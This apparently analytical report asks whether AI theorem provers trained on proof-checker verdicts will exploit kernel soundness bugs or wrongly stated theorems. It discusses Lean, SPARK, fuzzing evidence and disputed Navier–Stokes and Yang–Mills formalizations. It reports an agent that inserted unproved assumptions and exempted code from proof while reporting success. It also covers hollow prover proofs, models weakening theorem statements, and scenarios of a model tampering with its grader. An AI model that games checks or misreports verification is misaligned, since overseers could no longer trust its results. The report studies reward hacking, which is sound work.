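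Max thinks training on proof checkers will produce models that cheat, as training in other domains has. Thomas, who writes metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees and expects more soundness bugs. He is betting against Max because he thinks Lean users would notice the cheating quickly. Everyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including Claude, worked out that it was a cheat.

His main reason is that an exploit has to look normal however it is inspected, and few do. If you write out the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source, the front end reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Inspecting the definition in Lean's editor also produces an error. Anyone can automate the first test and run it on every definition in a suspicious proof. An investigator can also work from the exported file, which contains the proof's terms but no program that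 could interfere with the inspection.

Thomas is more worried about volume. A small exploit in a short proof is easy to spot, but models can write 100 million lines of code, and an exploit could be anywhere in them. Anthropic has already announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean in place of a conventional proof. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in a post quoted by Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean issued a joint statement of confidence in the proof after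 checking that the code stated the right hypothesis and running independent proof checkers on it.

No one can read 17 million lines, so confidence in the result depends heavily on those checkers and on whether anyone thinks to probe further. Kumar's disproof made people suspicious from the start because most mathematicians believe the Collatz conjecture. Most also believe the Riemann hypothesis, so a bogus proof of it would not raise suspicion in the same way.

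## Does an optimizer that is not looking for bugs reach the rare inputs that trigger them?

Most people who broke proof checkers in 2026 were trying to, or had told a model to try. A prover in training isn't looking for bugs. It writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the prover writes another. A soundness bug in the kernel does no harm during training if no attempt contains an input that triggers it. There are good reasons to expect that no attempt will trigger the deepest bugs.

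### Why a deep bug may stay out of reach

Suppose an exploit needs six unusual choices, and the model makes each of them in the right place in one attempt out of 100. If the choices are independent, it makes all six together in one attempt in a trillion. A checker that awarded a point for each correct choice would let the model learn them one at a time, in several hundred attempts. Real checkers only accept or reject a proof, so an attempt with five of the six choices scores 0, the same as an attempt with a misspelled lemma. Early in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training, Ren and colleagues also rewarded proofs that kept to the planned list of intermediate steps, but that reward does not increase as an attempt gets closer to triggering a kernel bug.

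Six is a realistic number of requirements. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture needed a metaprogram that bypassed the front end, a nested type, a phantom parameter, a meaningless expression in the right position, a derivation of False, and a separate flaw in nanoda.

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model has already produced, so the model learns nothing about a bug until it first triggers it. If each attempt triggers the bug with probability q and each training step includes B attempts, the first hit takes 1/(qB) steps on average. The table assumes 10,000 attempts per step, a little above DeepSeek's 8,192, and a run of 10,000 steps.

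| Chance q that one attempt triggers the bug | Average wait for the first hit | Chance of a hit during the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 100 steps | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 steps | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 million steps | 1% |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 million steps | 0.01% |

At one step per minute, 100 million steps take 190 years. The earlier growth equations leave out this limit because they average over infinitely many attempts. Under the natural gradient with a reward advantage of 0.5, they predict that a trick with a starting probability of one in a trillion reaches one half after about 55 units of training time. In a real run, the trick almost certainly never appears, so its probability never starts to grow.

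Training may also make a model less likely to produce odd text that might trigger a bug. As the model learns what works, it puts more probability on familiar patterns and less on everything else.

For some bugs, the probability q of reaching them may be exactly zero. Lean's release notes describe soundness bugs that only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process can exploit. Similarly, Lean's front end rejects the bad type in the Collatz disproof if someone writes it as ordinary source. If a prover's interface doesn't let it run metaprograms, sampling will never reach these bugs.

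### Easier exploits come first

An optimizer tends to find the exploits it stumbles on most often first, however important they are to a logician. If training makes 10,000 attempts per step, a loophole in the grading script that one attempt in 10,000 triggers will probably appear in the first step or two. If that loophole lets the model get any theorem accepted, exploiting a kernel bug earns no extra reward, so training does not favour it.

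DeepSeek's model fits this account, because a prover might write both parts of its trick, the failed `apply?` and the detour through another type level, while honestly trying to finish a proof. In Jiang's thread about the model, Thomas Zhu remarked that "it only takes the agent to write an apply? tactic once to find it". That is slightly too strong, since the trick also needed the detour, but two ordinary parts are far easier to hit upon than six strange ones.

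Easy loopholes are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five widely used Lean benchmarks with automatic checkers, which flagged 4,833 possible problems. The 398 that came with mechanical proof include counterexamples, theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, and unsound axioms. A model can "prove" a theorem with contradictory assumptions in a line or two, without knowing anything about the kernel.

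Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, described running Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal statements of unsolved conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected. The grading script banned 19 words, such as `sorry`, treated warnings as errors and checked axioms, but other Lean users pointed out that someone determined to cheat could get around it. The script accepted one proof, of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, after 178 seconds. The proof was valid, but Paul Lezeau then explained that the statement was a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, which somebody had wrongly labelled as open. One model on a tight budget is a weak search, but it still found this shallow way to "solve" an open problem.

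In the same discussion, in February 2026, Adomas Baliuka said he knew of no language model that had used tricks in Lean code to cheat on a benchmark. He expected it to happen eventually, especially when models are trained on the proof assistant's verdict. The hollow proofs from DeepSeek's model are not a counterexample, because they involved no tampering with Lean.

If easy exploits come first, each repair to the script makes the next-easiest exploit worth finding. GasStationManager argued in May 2025 that if a checker has a flaw, "with sufficient exploration the models will find it", and predicted a constant arms race. Rute questioned whether there would always be another bug. He replied that if developers do things right, only a small amount of heavily inspected code is open to attack, and they can back it up with other checkers and eventually a formal proof that the kernel is correct.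 He made an exception for "some sort of ingenious exploit", such as a true kernel bug.

GasStationManager's claim is true if q is above zero and "sufficient" exploration can be any amount, but that exploration could take 190 years. GasStationManager also conceded that trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough "for now", and worried about people who need to trust more than that, such as those who want guarantees about compiled programs.

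### What random testing has found

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. It provides a large body of evidence about how programs handle strange inputs when nobody is aiming at a particular bug.

Fuzzers have been very successful at finding bugs in solvers such as Z3. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a simple fuzzer that takes an existing formula and swaps one operator for another that accepts the same kinds of values, such as "less than" for "at least". It then gives the new formula to two solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one reports that the formula can be true and the other that it cannot, at least one of them is wrong.

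The method found soundness bugs in both Z3 and CVC4. Z3 mishandled a bitwise operation with three arguments and lacked an axiom for converting integers to strings. CVC4 had an inadmissible rule for simplifying square roots and a faulty rule for the sizes of sets. One bug, in a Z3 procedure for removing quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), had been there since version 4.8.5.

These results suggest that a bug nobody has reported can still be close to ordinary input. The fuzzer found such bugs by making small changes to existing formulas, with no information about how either solver worked and no reward for getting close to a bug.

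Proof kernels are harder targets, though. A formula can reach almost any part of a solver directly, whereas a kernel receives only what the front end passes on, unless a metaprogram bypasses the front end. The fuzzer's job is also easier because it succeeds whenever the two solvers disagree, in either direction and about any formula. A prover gains only if the kernel accepts something invalid and the prover can turn that mistake into a proof of the theorem it was given. Most kernel malfunctions would make the proof fail.

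Compiler researchers have had the same argument as the proof-assistant community for years. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and a miscompilation is a bug that makes it silently produce wrong machine code. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, write that talks on compiler fuzzing often prompt questions about whether the bugs it finds matter. Critics suspect that the artificial programs fuzzers write have little in common with real ones.

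To find out, Marcozzi and colleagues studied 45 repaired miscompilation bugs in Clang/LLVM, a widely used C and C++ compiler. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, users had reported 10, and a formal verification project had uncovered the other 8. For each bug, the researchers modified the compiler to print a warning when the faulty code went wrong. They compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system, over 10 million lines in all, with both the faulty and the repaired compiler, compared the machine code, and ran the packages' own tests where it differed. The experiments took about five months of machine time.

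| Source of the bugs | Bugs | Faulty code ran on at least one package | Changed the machine code of at least one package | Failed package tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzers | 27 | 27 | 12 | 1 (the zsh shell) |
| Users | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 (the leveldb database) |
| Formal verification | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

They repeated the tests on SQLite, a database with an unusually thorough test suite, and found one more failure caused by a bug that a fuzzer had discovered. The miscompiled code was in SQLite's test program, not in SQLite itself. They also examined a sample of the changed machine code by hand, and found that the changes either had no effect on the program's behavior or affected it only in very specific circumstances.

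This is good evidence that the rare-input objection holds for people, and it agrees with the record of soundness bugs in proof assistants. A mature tool can contain dozens of bugs that almost never harm anyone's work.

The user-reported bugs had each already affected a real program, yet they were no more likely than the fuzzer-found bugs to affect these packages. So finding a bug with a fuzzer is poor evidence that nothing else will trigger it.

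"Seldom" also covers a wide range of rates. Of the 8,284 successful compilations across 27 fuzzer-found bugs and 309 packages, one led to a failed test. That rate would be negligible for one mathematician but is far above every rate in the exploration table. The comparison is loose because a package averages over 30,000 lines and a failed test is a much weaker event than a forged theorem. But a developer who makes 10,000 attempts per step can conclude very little from a rate that looks this low to a user.

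### A clean audit of published proofs

If the objection is right, nearly all of the provers' published proofs should be sound. *ProofGate* tested this on 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover and found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones and those that come with trusting compiled code. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs also passed a stricter rule that allows only the standard axioms. The other 11 used the compiled-code tactic, which GasStationManager had already noticed.

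The hollow proof that Lean users had found the year before was one of 439 miniF2F proofs in DeepSeek's original release. In May 2025 a user called RexWang ran an axiom check on all of them in Lean 4.9.0 and reported in Jiang's thread that every one passed except the proof with `apply?`. DeepSeek later replaced its release and removed the hollow proof, which left 438, so *ProofGate* probably audited the corrected set. The audit covered only miniF2F, so it did not include the small model's hollow PutnamBench proofs.

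The audit is therefore compatible with the known cheating. It is also limited because a release normally contains one proof for each theorem the model solved, and most of those theorems have fairly easy real proofs. Exploits, if there are any, should be concentrated among theorems that the model can't otherwise prove. Some releases can't be audited at all. According to *ProofGate*, the miniF2F "proofs" released for another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, are the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

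Listing axioms does not expose a kernel bug. When Lean's kernel miscalculated the remainder of 1 divided by 0, Lean listed no axioms for the resulting proof of 1 = 0. *ProofGate* checked each prover's output against the mathlib version that prover used, so a proof that exploited a bug in that version's kernel could have passed the axiom check. Its search for counterexamples might have caught a false theorem, but not an invalid proof of a true one. A clean result is therefore evidence about missing proofs and extra axioms, but hardly any evidence about kernel bugs.

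DeepSeek's failures are better evidence than its successes of how rarely it gets a false proof past the grading script. The large model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test set with 8,192 attempts per problem, leaving 27 of 244 problems unsolved. On PutnamBench, it left 609 of 658 unsolved with 1,024 attempts each. The script therefore rejected all of the roughly 845,000 attempts at these 636 problems. If the attempts were independent, the chance that this model would get a false proof past this script was probably below about one in 280,000 per attempt on these problems. Attempts at the same problem resemble each other, so the true limit is higher.

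The `apply?` loophole was open all that time. The small model ran on the same version of Lean with a similar number of PutnamBench attempts, about 674,000, and DeepSeek acknowledged that Lean had accepted several of the small model's hollow proofs. The two models used the loophole at very different rates. So q depends on the model, how it was trained, and whether it reasons before it writes, as well as on the checker, and nobody can determine it from the kernel's source code.

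### Language models do not sample at random

The trillion-to-one figure came from multiplying six independent chances. A language model can avoid most of that multiplication.

The exploit may already be in the model's training data. Lean's release notes, its public bug reports and Rocq's list of critical bugs are all on the web, often with a short example that proves False. A model trained on such an example can reproduce the whole sequence from memory, without making six lucky choices. Developers of AI provers also tend to stay on old versions of the proof assistant. In April 2025 DeepSeek was still using Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old, and Auguste Poiroux guessed that its tools and data were built around that version. If the chosen version has a soundness bug that Lean's developers fixed later, but before the model's training text was collected, the bug is public and still open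 in the training environment. But a model working on an inequality is unlikely to recall a report about nested types, so it may never use the bug.

The steps that make up an exploit may also be useful in honest proofs. David Xu pointed out in Jiang's thread that Lean code can run operating-system commands, so a model could in principle tamper with the program that grades it. Zhu thought this very unlikely, because nothing like it appears in the training data. Alex Meiburg disagreed, and imagined a model that needs a large number partway through a proof and calls Python from Lean to calculate it. The proof is correct, so training rewards it, and the model gets into the habit of calling outside programs. Later, stuck on another problem, it uses the same access to change the test. Zhu accepted the criticism, though Meiburg added that he saw no need to worry until somebody observed a model making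 such a call.

In Meiburg's scenario, the optimizer in effect gets partial credit toward triggering the bug, which a yes-or-no verdict was supposed to prevent. In the six-choice example, suppose training on honest proofs raises the frequency of three of the choices from one attempt in 100 to one in two, because metaprograms and unusual types help with real theorems. The chance of making all six choices in one attempt rises from one in a trillion to about one in 8 million. At 10,000 attempts per step, the average wait falls from 100 million steps to 800.

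DeepSeek splits hard theorems into smaller steps, which makes real progress easier to reward. But a model sometimes writes a false step, as it did in the invalid miniF2F proof, and then only an exploit can prove that step. Poiroux wondered whether `apply?` had been the only way for the model to get unstuck.

Finally, a coding agent sees the checker's error messages as well as whether its proof was accepted. If it tries something odd and the error changes from "unknown name" to "type mismatch", it can tell that it got further. Within a single session, these messages can lead the agent towards a flaw one step at a time. A capable model can also reason about them. If it is trying to prove a false statement, it might conclude that it can succeed only through a fault in the checker, and start deliberately looking for one even though nobody asked it to.

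How far the arithmetic applies depends on this last possibility. The exploration table describes DeepSeek's 2025 setup well, because that model wrote its proof in one go and never saw an error message. The table is much less accurate for an agent with a terminal, a copy of Lean's source code and several hours. The agents that deliberately searched for bugs in 2026 needed days, not centuries, and an agent that changed its aim halfway through a task would have the same abilities.

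### Longer proofs and freer languages

A longer proof has more chances to contain something unusual. If a model triggers some kernel bug once per trillion lines, a 100-line proof has a one in 10 billion chance of triggering it, and a 13-million-line proof, the length of Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, has a chance of about one in 77,000. This calculation overstates the danger, because a bug lets a false proof pass only if it is triggered at a wrong step. But generated proofs are also more unusual, line for line, than handwritten ones, and could trigger bugs like Rocq's old one with types of more than 256 cases.

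Which parts of a file a model may write matters at least as much as how much it writes. DeepSeek's setup fixed the theorem statement and let the model write only what followed. Frederick Pu noted in Jiang's thread that in combinatorics problems, models may also write code before the statement, which can change the statement's meaning. David Xu showed this with a few lines that redefine the square root notation so that √x means x. Lean then accepts a one-word proof that 2 = √2. GasStationManager ran the file through SafeVerify, which rejected the proof because its theorem did not match the reference copy.

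Leni Aniva preferred to restrict what a model can submit. Aniva's interface for provers, Pantograph, accepts one tactic at a time and rejects any that leaves a `sorry` behind. The model never submits a whole file to the front end, where Aniva thinks it could cheat by adding new axioms. This restriction would prevent most of the exploits in the last two sections, but it would also rule out the definitions, notation and custom tactics that make large formalizations practical and that most of the recent headline results depend on.

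### What would settle it

The rare-input objection holds only if q, the chance that a single attempt triggers a kernel bug, stays below roughly one in the total number of attempts throughout training, even after the model has become good at writing metaprograms. One route to a kernel bug is enough for the opposing argument, provided each part of that route is either something the model remembers or something useful in honest proofs.

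Developers can't directly measure a chance of one in a trillion, but they could count how often attempts include steps that could lead to an exploit, such as defining nested types, calling the kernel from a metaprogram or starting an outside program. If those counts stayed near zero over 100 million attempts, that would support the objection, while a steady rise during training would weaken it long before any exploit worked.

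The 2026 bug reports also allow a retrospective test. According to VulnCheck, every Lean 4 release before July 2026 contained the phantom-parameter bug. A developer who kept the accepted proofs from an earlier training run could recheck them with a current kernel. If a proof passed the old kernel and now fails because of a soundness fix, the model found a kernel bug during ordinary training. The test would work better on exported proof terms, which carry the definitions and theorems they depend on, than on source text, which can fail to compile for unrelated reasons. When RexWang moved DeepSeek's proofs from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because theorems in the library had new names. A clean result would rule out only the bugs known by then.

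New runs could use a variant of the canaries, which GasStationManager proposed in the same post. The developer adds a statement and its negation to the training problems, and if the checker accepts proofs of both, it has a bug. Nobody has to know in advance which is false, so the statement can be an open conjecture that a model would seriously try to settle. If the checker never accepted both proofs in 100 million attempts at such pairs, q for that model would probably be below about one in 33 million on problems of that kind. If it did accept both, the model's reasoning, if the developer kept it, might show whether the model found the bug by accident or searched for it.

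## Is a wrong theorem statement a more likely failure than a wrong checker?

If a theorem statement is misformalized, a prover can earn credit for the intended theorem without proving it, even though every checker correctly accepts the proof. The prover doesn't need a metaprogram or luck with rare inputs to do this, so the arguments that deep kernel bugs are out of reach do not apply.

### How a statement goes wrong

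A well-known puzzle asks for positive whole numbers a, b and c that make a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) equal to 4. It looks like a school exercise, but the numbers in the smallest solution have about 80 digits. A Lean user might state and prove it like this:

```
theorem puzzle : ∃ a b c : Nat, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
    a / (b + c) + b / (a + c) + c / (a + b) = 4 :=
  ⟨8, 1, 1, by decide⟩
```

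The statement copies the puzzle symbol for symbol, and the last line proves it with the numbers 8, 1 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic those numbers give 4 + 1/9 + 1/9. But the statement declares a, b and c as natural numbers (`Nat`), and Lean's division rounds down on natural numbers, so 8/2 is 4 and each 1/9 is 0. The kernel does this arithmetic correctly and the theorem is true, but it is a different problem from the puzzle.

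An author who spots the rounding might switch to integers with exact fractions and, in rewriting the statement, forget to require that a, b and c be positive. The puzzle then has the small solution 11, 4 and −1, because 11/3 + 4/10 − 1/15 = 4. Omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem that something exists easier to prove, whereas it makes a theorem about all numbers harder to prove or false, because the claim has to cover more cases.

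Division by zero causes a similar problem. Lean requires every function to return a value, so its library defines 1/0 as 0. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is therefore false on paper and true in Lean. The convention can also make a true claim false. "If x ≥ 0 and 1/x < 2, then x > 1/2" is true on paper, where writing 1/x implies that x is not zero, but false in Lean, where x = 0 is a counterexample.

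Contradictory assumptions are harder to see, because each one can look harmless. Suppose a problem describes a sequence by the rule f(n) = f(n − 1) + 1 for every natural number n. A human reader takes the rule to start at n = 1. In Lean it also covers n = 0, where 0 − 1 evaluates to 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so the rule becomes f(0) = f(0) + 1. No sequence satisfies this, so any conclusion about the sequence can be proved.

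A theorem statement can also be wrong because its definitions are wrong. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) told Lean users that he had formalized a proof of the Yang–Mills problem, an open question in mathematical physics, in 9,250 lines with no axioms and no `sorry`. His final theorem, which relies on a framework he developed himself, asserts that certain objects satisfy a condition named `is_pure_su3_ym`. Lean can check that the objects satisfy the condition, but not that the condition describes Yang–Mills theory. The absence of axioms is no evidence either way, because an author can put what an axiom would assume into a definition instead.

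Program specifications fail in much the same ways. A specification for a sorting function that requires only that the output be in order is vacuous, or close to it, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### How often benchmark statements are wrong

Benchmarks give the best counts of these failures, because many people work on the same statements and compare results. On PutnamBench, correcting for two faulty statements cut DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 49 to 47. Those two are 0.3% of all 658 problems but 4% of the 49 solved ones. A prover solves nearly every statement that an error has made trivial and fails on most of the others, so these errors make up a larger share of its successes than of the benchmark. No one detected a false success caused by a kernel bug in this sample.

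The 0.3% is a lower bound because it counts only faults that raised the prover's score. When a fault makes a statement false, the prover loses a point, and the loss looks like an ordinary failure on a hard problem. The known case in miniF2F, one of the 244 test problems (0.4%), is also a faulty statement that helped the prover, DeepSeek's model.

Automatic audits find far more, though their results are harder to interpret. Only about 8% of the possible problems that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* flagged came with a mechanical proof, and some of the others may be false alarms. A search for counterexamples and contradictions misses some faults. It would pass the puzzle theorem above, which is true and has consistent assumptions, because only someone who knows the original puzzle can tell that the theorem misstates it.

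Faulty theorem statements also give a model a reason to exploit the checker, because that is the only way to score on a false theorem. Cleaning up a training set therefore also removes an incentive to break the checker.

### Navier–Stokes: a verified theorem and an unverified paper

In autumn 2026, the relation between written mathematics and its formal version became a public issue for two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. One asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that it can, together with a Lean formalization. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument, and OpenAI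 claims to have established statements C and D of the official problem description.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the paper and finds that their arguments differ. It separates two tasks that people often confuse. In the easier one, a correct Lean statement of the theorem already exists, and the model uses the paper's proof as a guide for finding a Lean proof. In the harder one, the model has to translate the paper itself, including every lemma and argument. A successful compile is evidence only about the easier task.

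In a toy experiment, researchers took the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and wrote a wrong proof of it using the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT found the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the successful compile as a check on the written argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

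OpenAI's paper describes two discrepancies in detail. One is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first m derivatives of the output of an operation that undoes a kind of differentiation, using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both proofs add up contributions over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, and the total is finite if the contributions shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The paper uses contributions that shrink like the inverse cube, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

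The other discrepancy is in a pressure bound that the paper needs to show that two solutions coincide. The Lean version also involves the local size of the velocity gradient and reaches its bound by a different method. It isn't weaker in every respect, since it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound holds only at almost every moment.

Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code proves the result. Hansen told the press the same, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The company's repository describes the Lean files as formalizing the "results" in the paper, which fits that reply. Two examples also can't show how much of a long paper differs from its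 formalization, and matching a lemma to its Lean counterpart takes judgement.

Whether this is a false verification depends on the intended claim. If the short formal statement is right, we know whether a smooth flow can break down. But anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse Lemma 8.6 is relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

The mismatch follows from the reward. The model revises its Lean proof until the checker accepts it, and no step compares that proof with the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the written argument has a gap, the model has an incentive to find a different proof. They suspect that OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has the same problem, but they had made only preliminary checks when they wrote.

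They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can always answer. This is because a phrase may or may not describe anything. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" names a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. This is a worst-case result, and most theorem statements contain no such phrase. It rules out a general-purpose tool that certifies translations, but a mathematician can still check a particular statement.

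### Yang–Mills: which theorem did the proof establish?

The Yang–Mills dispute is about the headline theorem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks mathematicians to construct the theory rigorously and show that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part.

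Stating that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists requires formal definitions of a quantum field theory and of what makes one a Yang–Mills theory, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. OpenAI convened five physicists to examine the statement. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the formalization, about a million lines of code, but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand".

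In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. They had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed. They think a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. Any kernel would have accepted the weaker theorem, and it took specialists to notice that it fell short.

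Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the result still falls short. In his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he says it is untrue that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. His objection concerns a condition in the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. A common way to construct a theory is to take a series of approximations and use a compactness argument to show that some of them approach a limit. This can prove that a limit exists while revealing little about it. Jaffe and Witten excluded such proofs unless they also establish properties of the limit. When OpenAI made its announcement, Woit had already asked in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* what it means for the theory to exist in infinite space if nobody knows enough about it to tell whether it has a mass gap.

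The committee has some authority on this point, because Jaffe is one of its five members and co-wrote the condition. Mint reported that Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though he expects it to change little in how physicists work. But OpenAI chose the committee, and a proof that a limit is a Yang–Mills theory may not show that it has every property the prize description requires. Woit and the committee disagree about what the words "Yang–Mills theory exists" imply, which no checker can decide, but neither disputes the kernel's result.

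OpenAI's boldest claim was a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics, and Woit's criticism is strongest here. He objects that the construction includes no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles mass. The committee has released that material but warned that it does not endorse it. A flawless Lean proof can still have very little to do with the claim in the press release.

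### Security software that passed every proof

Software offers clearer evidence than mathematics about wrong specifications, because engineers can run a program and see what it does. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for formal verification. SPARK's GNATprove tool generates proof obligations, the conditions that the code must meet, and passes them to solvers such as Z3. A human supervisor gave high-level direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, but the software still had defects.

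One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the official tests for the smallest version passed. Tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The other was in SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides of a connection compute encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The initial handshake appeared to work because it does not use those keys. The program failed at the first encrypted packet when it talked to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

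In the FrodoKEM case, which Philipp describes as a correct proof of a wrong specification, the specification is better described as nearly vacuous. For both modules, GNATprove had established only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. A routine that always returned zeros could pass that check. The agents proved full functional correctness only for a handful of components whose mathematics is simple enough to model, including the hash functions and the AES cipher. No complete protocol was proved to follow its standard. The specifications were weakest where the design was most complicated, and most users who read the word "verified" would not know that.

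The agents also weakened the specification, perhaps on purpose, which made the check easier to pass by reducing what they had to prove. When an early agent could not prove some obligations in another encryption module, it used a command that tells GNATprove to assume a fact, then reported success. Philipp's instructions now forbid this, but the agent later marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban the exemption, because some code, such as network access, needs it.

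None of the defects that Philipp describes came from a fault in the prover, even though GNATprove has no small kernel that rechecks everything and relies on solvers with a long record of soundness bugs. This is the best evidence here that, in practice, wrong specifications are a more common failure than wrong checkers. But it comes from one project, and a prover bug that hid no real defect would have gone unnoticed.

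### The two failures compared

| | Wrong statement | Wrong checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the faulty part | Whoever states the theorem, sometimes the model itself, and afresh for each theorem | A few specialists, once for all users |
| How common the fault is | Known faults made 0.3% of PutnamBench's problems, and 4% of one prover's successes, too easy | Several known kernel bugs a year, but no confirmed case of a prover exploiting one in ordinary training |
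| How people detect it | They read the statement and its definitions, and test consequences | They look for a proof of False, or recheck proofs with another kernel |
| What optimization does to it | Exploits a fault already in a fixed statement, and selects for easy statements when the model may choose them | Raises the chance of hitting a bug with every further attempt |

Wrong statements are more common than wrong checkers in large part because of who writes the statements. Thousands of people, and now models, write them, and many are new to Lean or to the subject. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) proposed that the community prepare files with agreed statements of open problems, so that anyone who claims a solution has a fixed target. Comparator needs such a file, but as Rute acknowledged, someone trustworthy still has to write it.

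In the same discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow thought this could work for famous conjectures but saw much less hope for an ordinary lemma in a preprint. Even with an honest and cooperative author, he thought, the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the written one.

All the definitions a theorem statement uses also form a kind of trusted base. Joseph Myers noted that *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, contained over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code that mathlib lacked. An error in those lines could change the meaning of many problems at once. A statement that uses only mathlib's definitions is safer, because many other proofs depend on them and would expose most mistakes.

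A soundness bug in the checker is easier to detect than a wrong statement, because a proof of False shows that the bug exists, whereas a wrong statement may have no symptom. The most practical way to test a statement is to derive consequences that people already know. In the puzzle, setting a, b and c to 1 should give 3/2, but Lean gives 0, which exposes the rounding. The physicists' stronger tests of the Yang–Mills theorem worked the same way, with harder mathematics. On the other hand, a mathematician can find a wrong statement without knowing how a kernel works.

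A smaller trusted base does not help with any of this. If Lean's kernel shrank to a hundred lines that everyone had read, it would still accept the puzzle theorem, and so would every independent checker, because the proof is valid.

### What happens when the model chooses the statement

A fixed theorem statement limits what optimization can do. More attempts can't make a sound statement wrong. A strong enough prover will exploit a faulty one to earn the reward, but further search then adds nothing. People also tend to discover the fault, because a suspiciously short proof of a hard problem leads them to check the statement, and the fault does not return once they correct it.

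When the model writes the theorem statement, the chance of ending up with a wrong one grows with the number of versions it tries. Suppose that 0.3% of a model's formalizations of an open problem contain an error that makes them easy to prove. A single formalization will almost certainly be sound, but a batch of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one easy version. If the real problem is out of reach, a developer who keeps whichever version comes with an accepted proof will keep an easy one.

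Training speeds up the drift. Suppose a model writes faithful statements 99% of the time and weakened ones 1% of the time, and can prove 2% of the faithful statements and 90% of the weakened ones. If each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the mix of accepted attempts, the odds of weakening grow 45-fold per round. The model weakens 31% of its statements after one round and 95% after two.

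Models already write weakened theorem statements by mistake, whereas finding a deep kernel bug takes luck. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, warned in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026) that language models rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. He gave no figures. He prefers models that show their reasoning, so that he can see how they interpreted his question.

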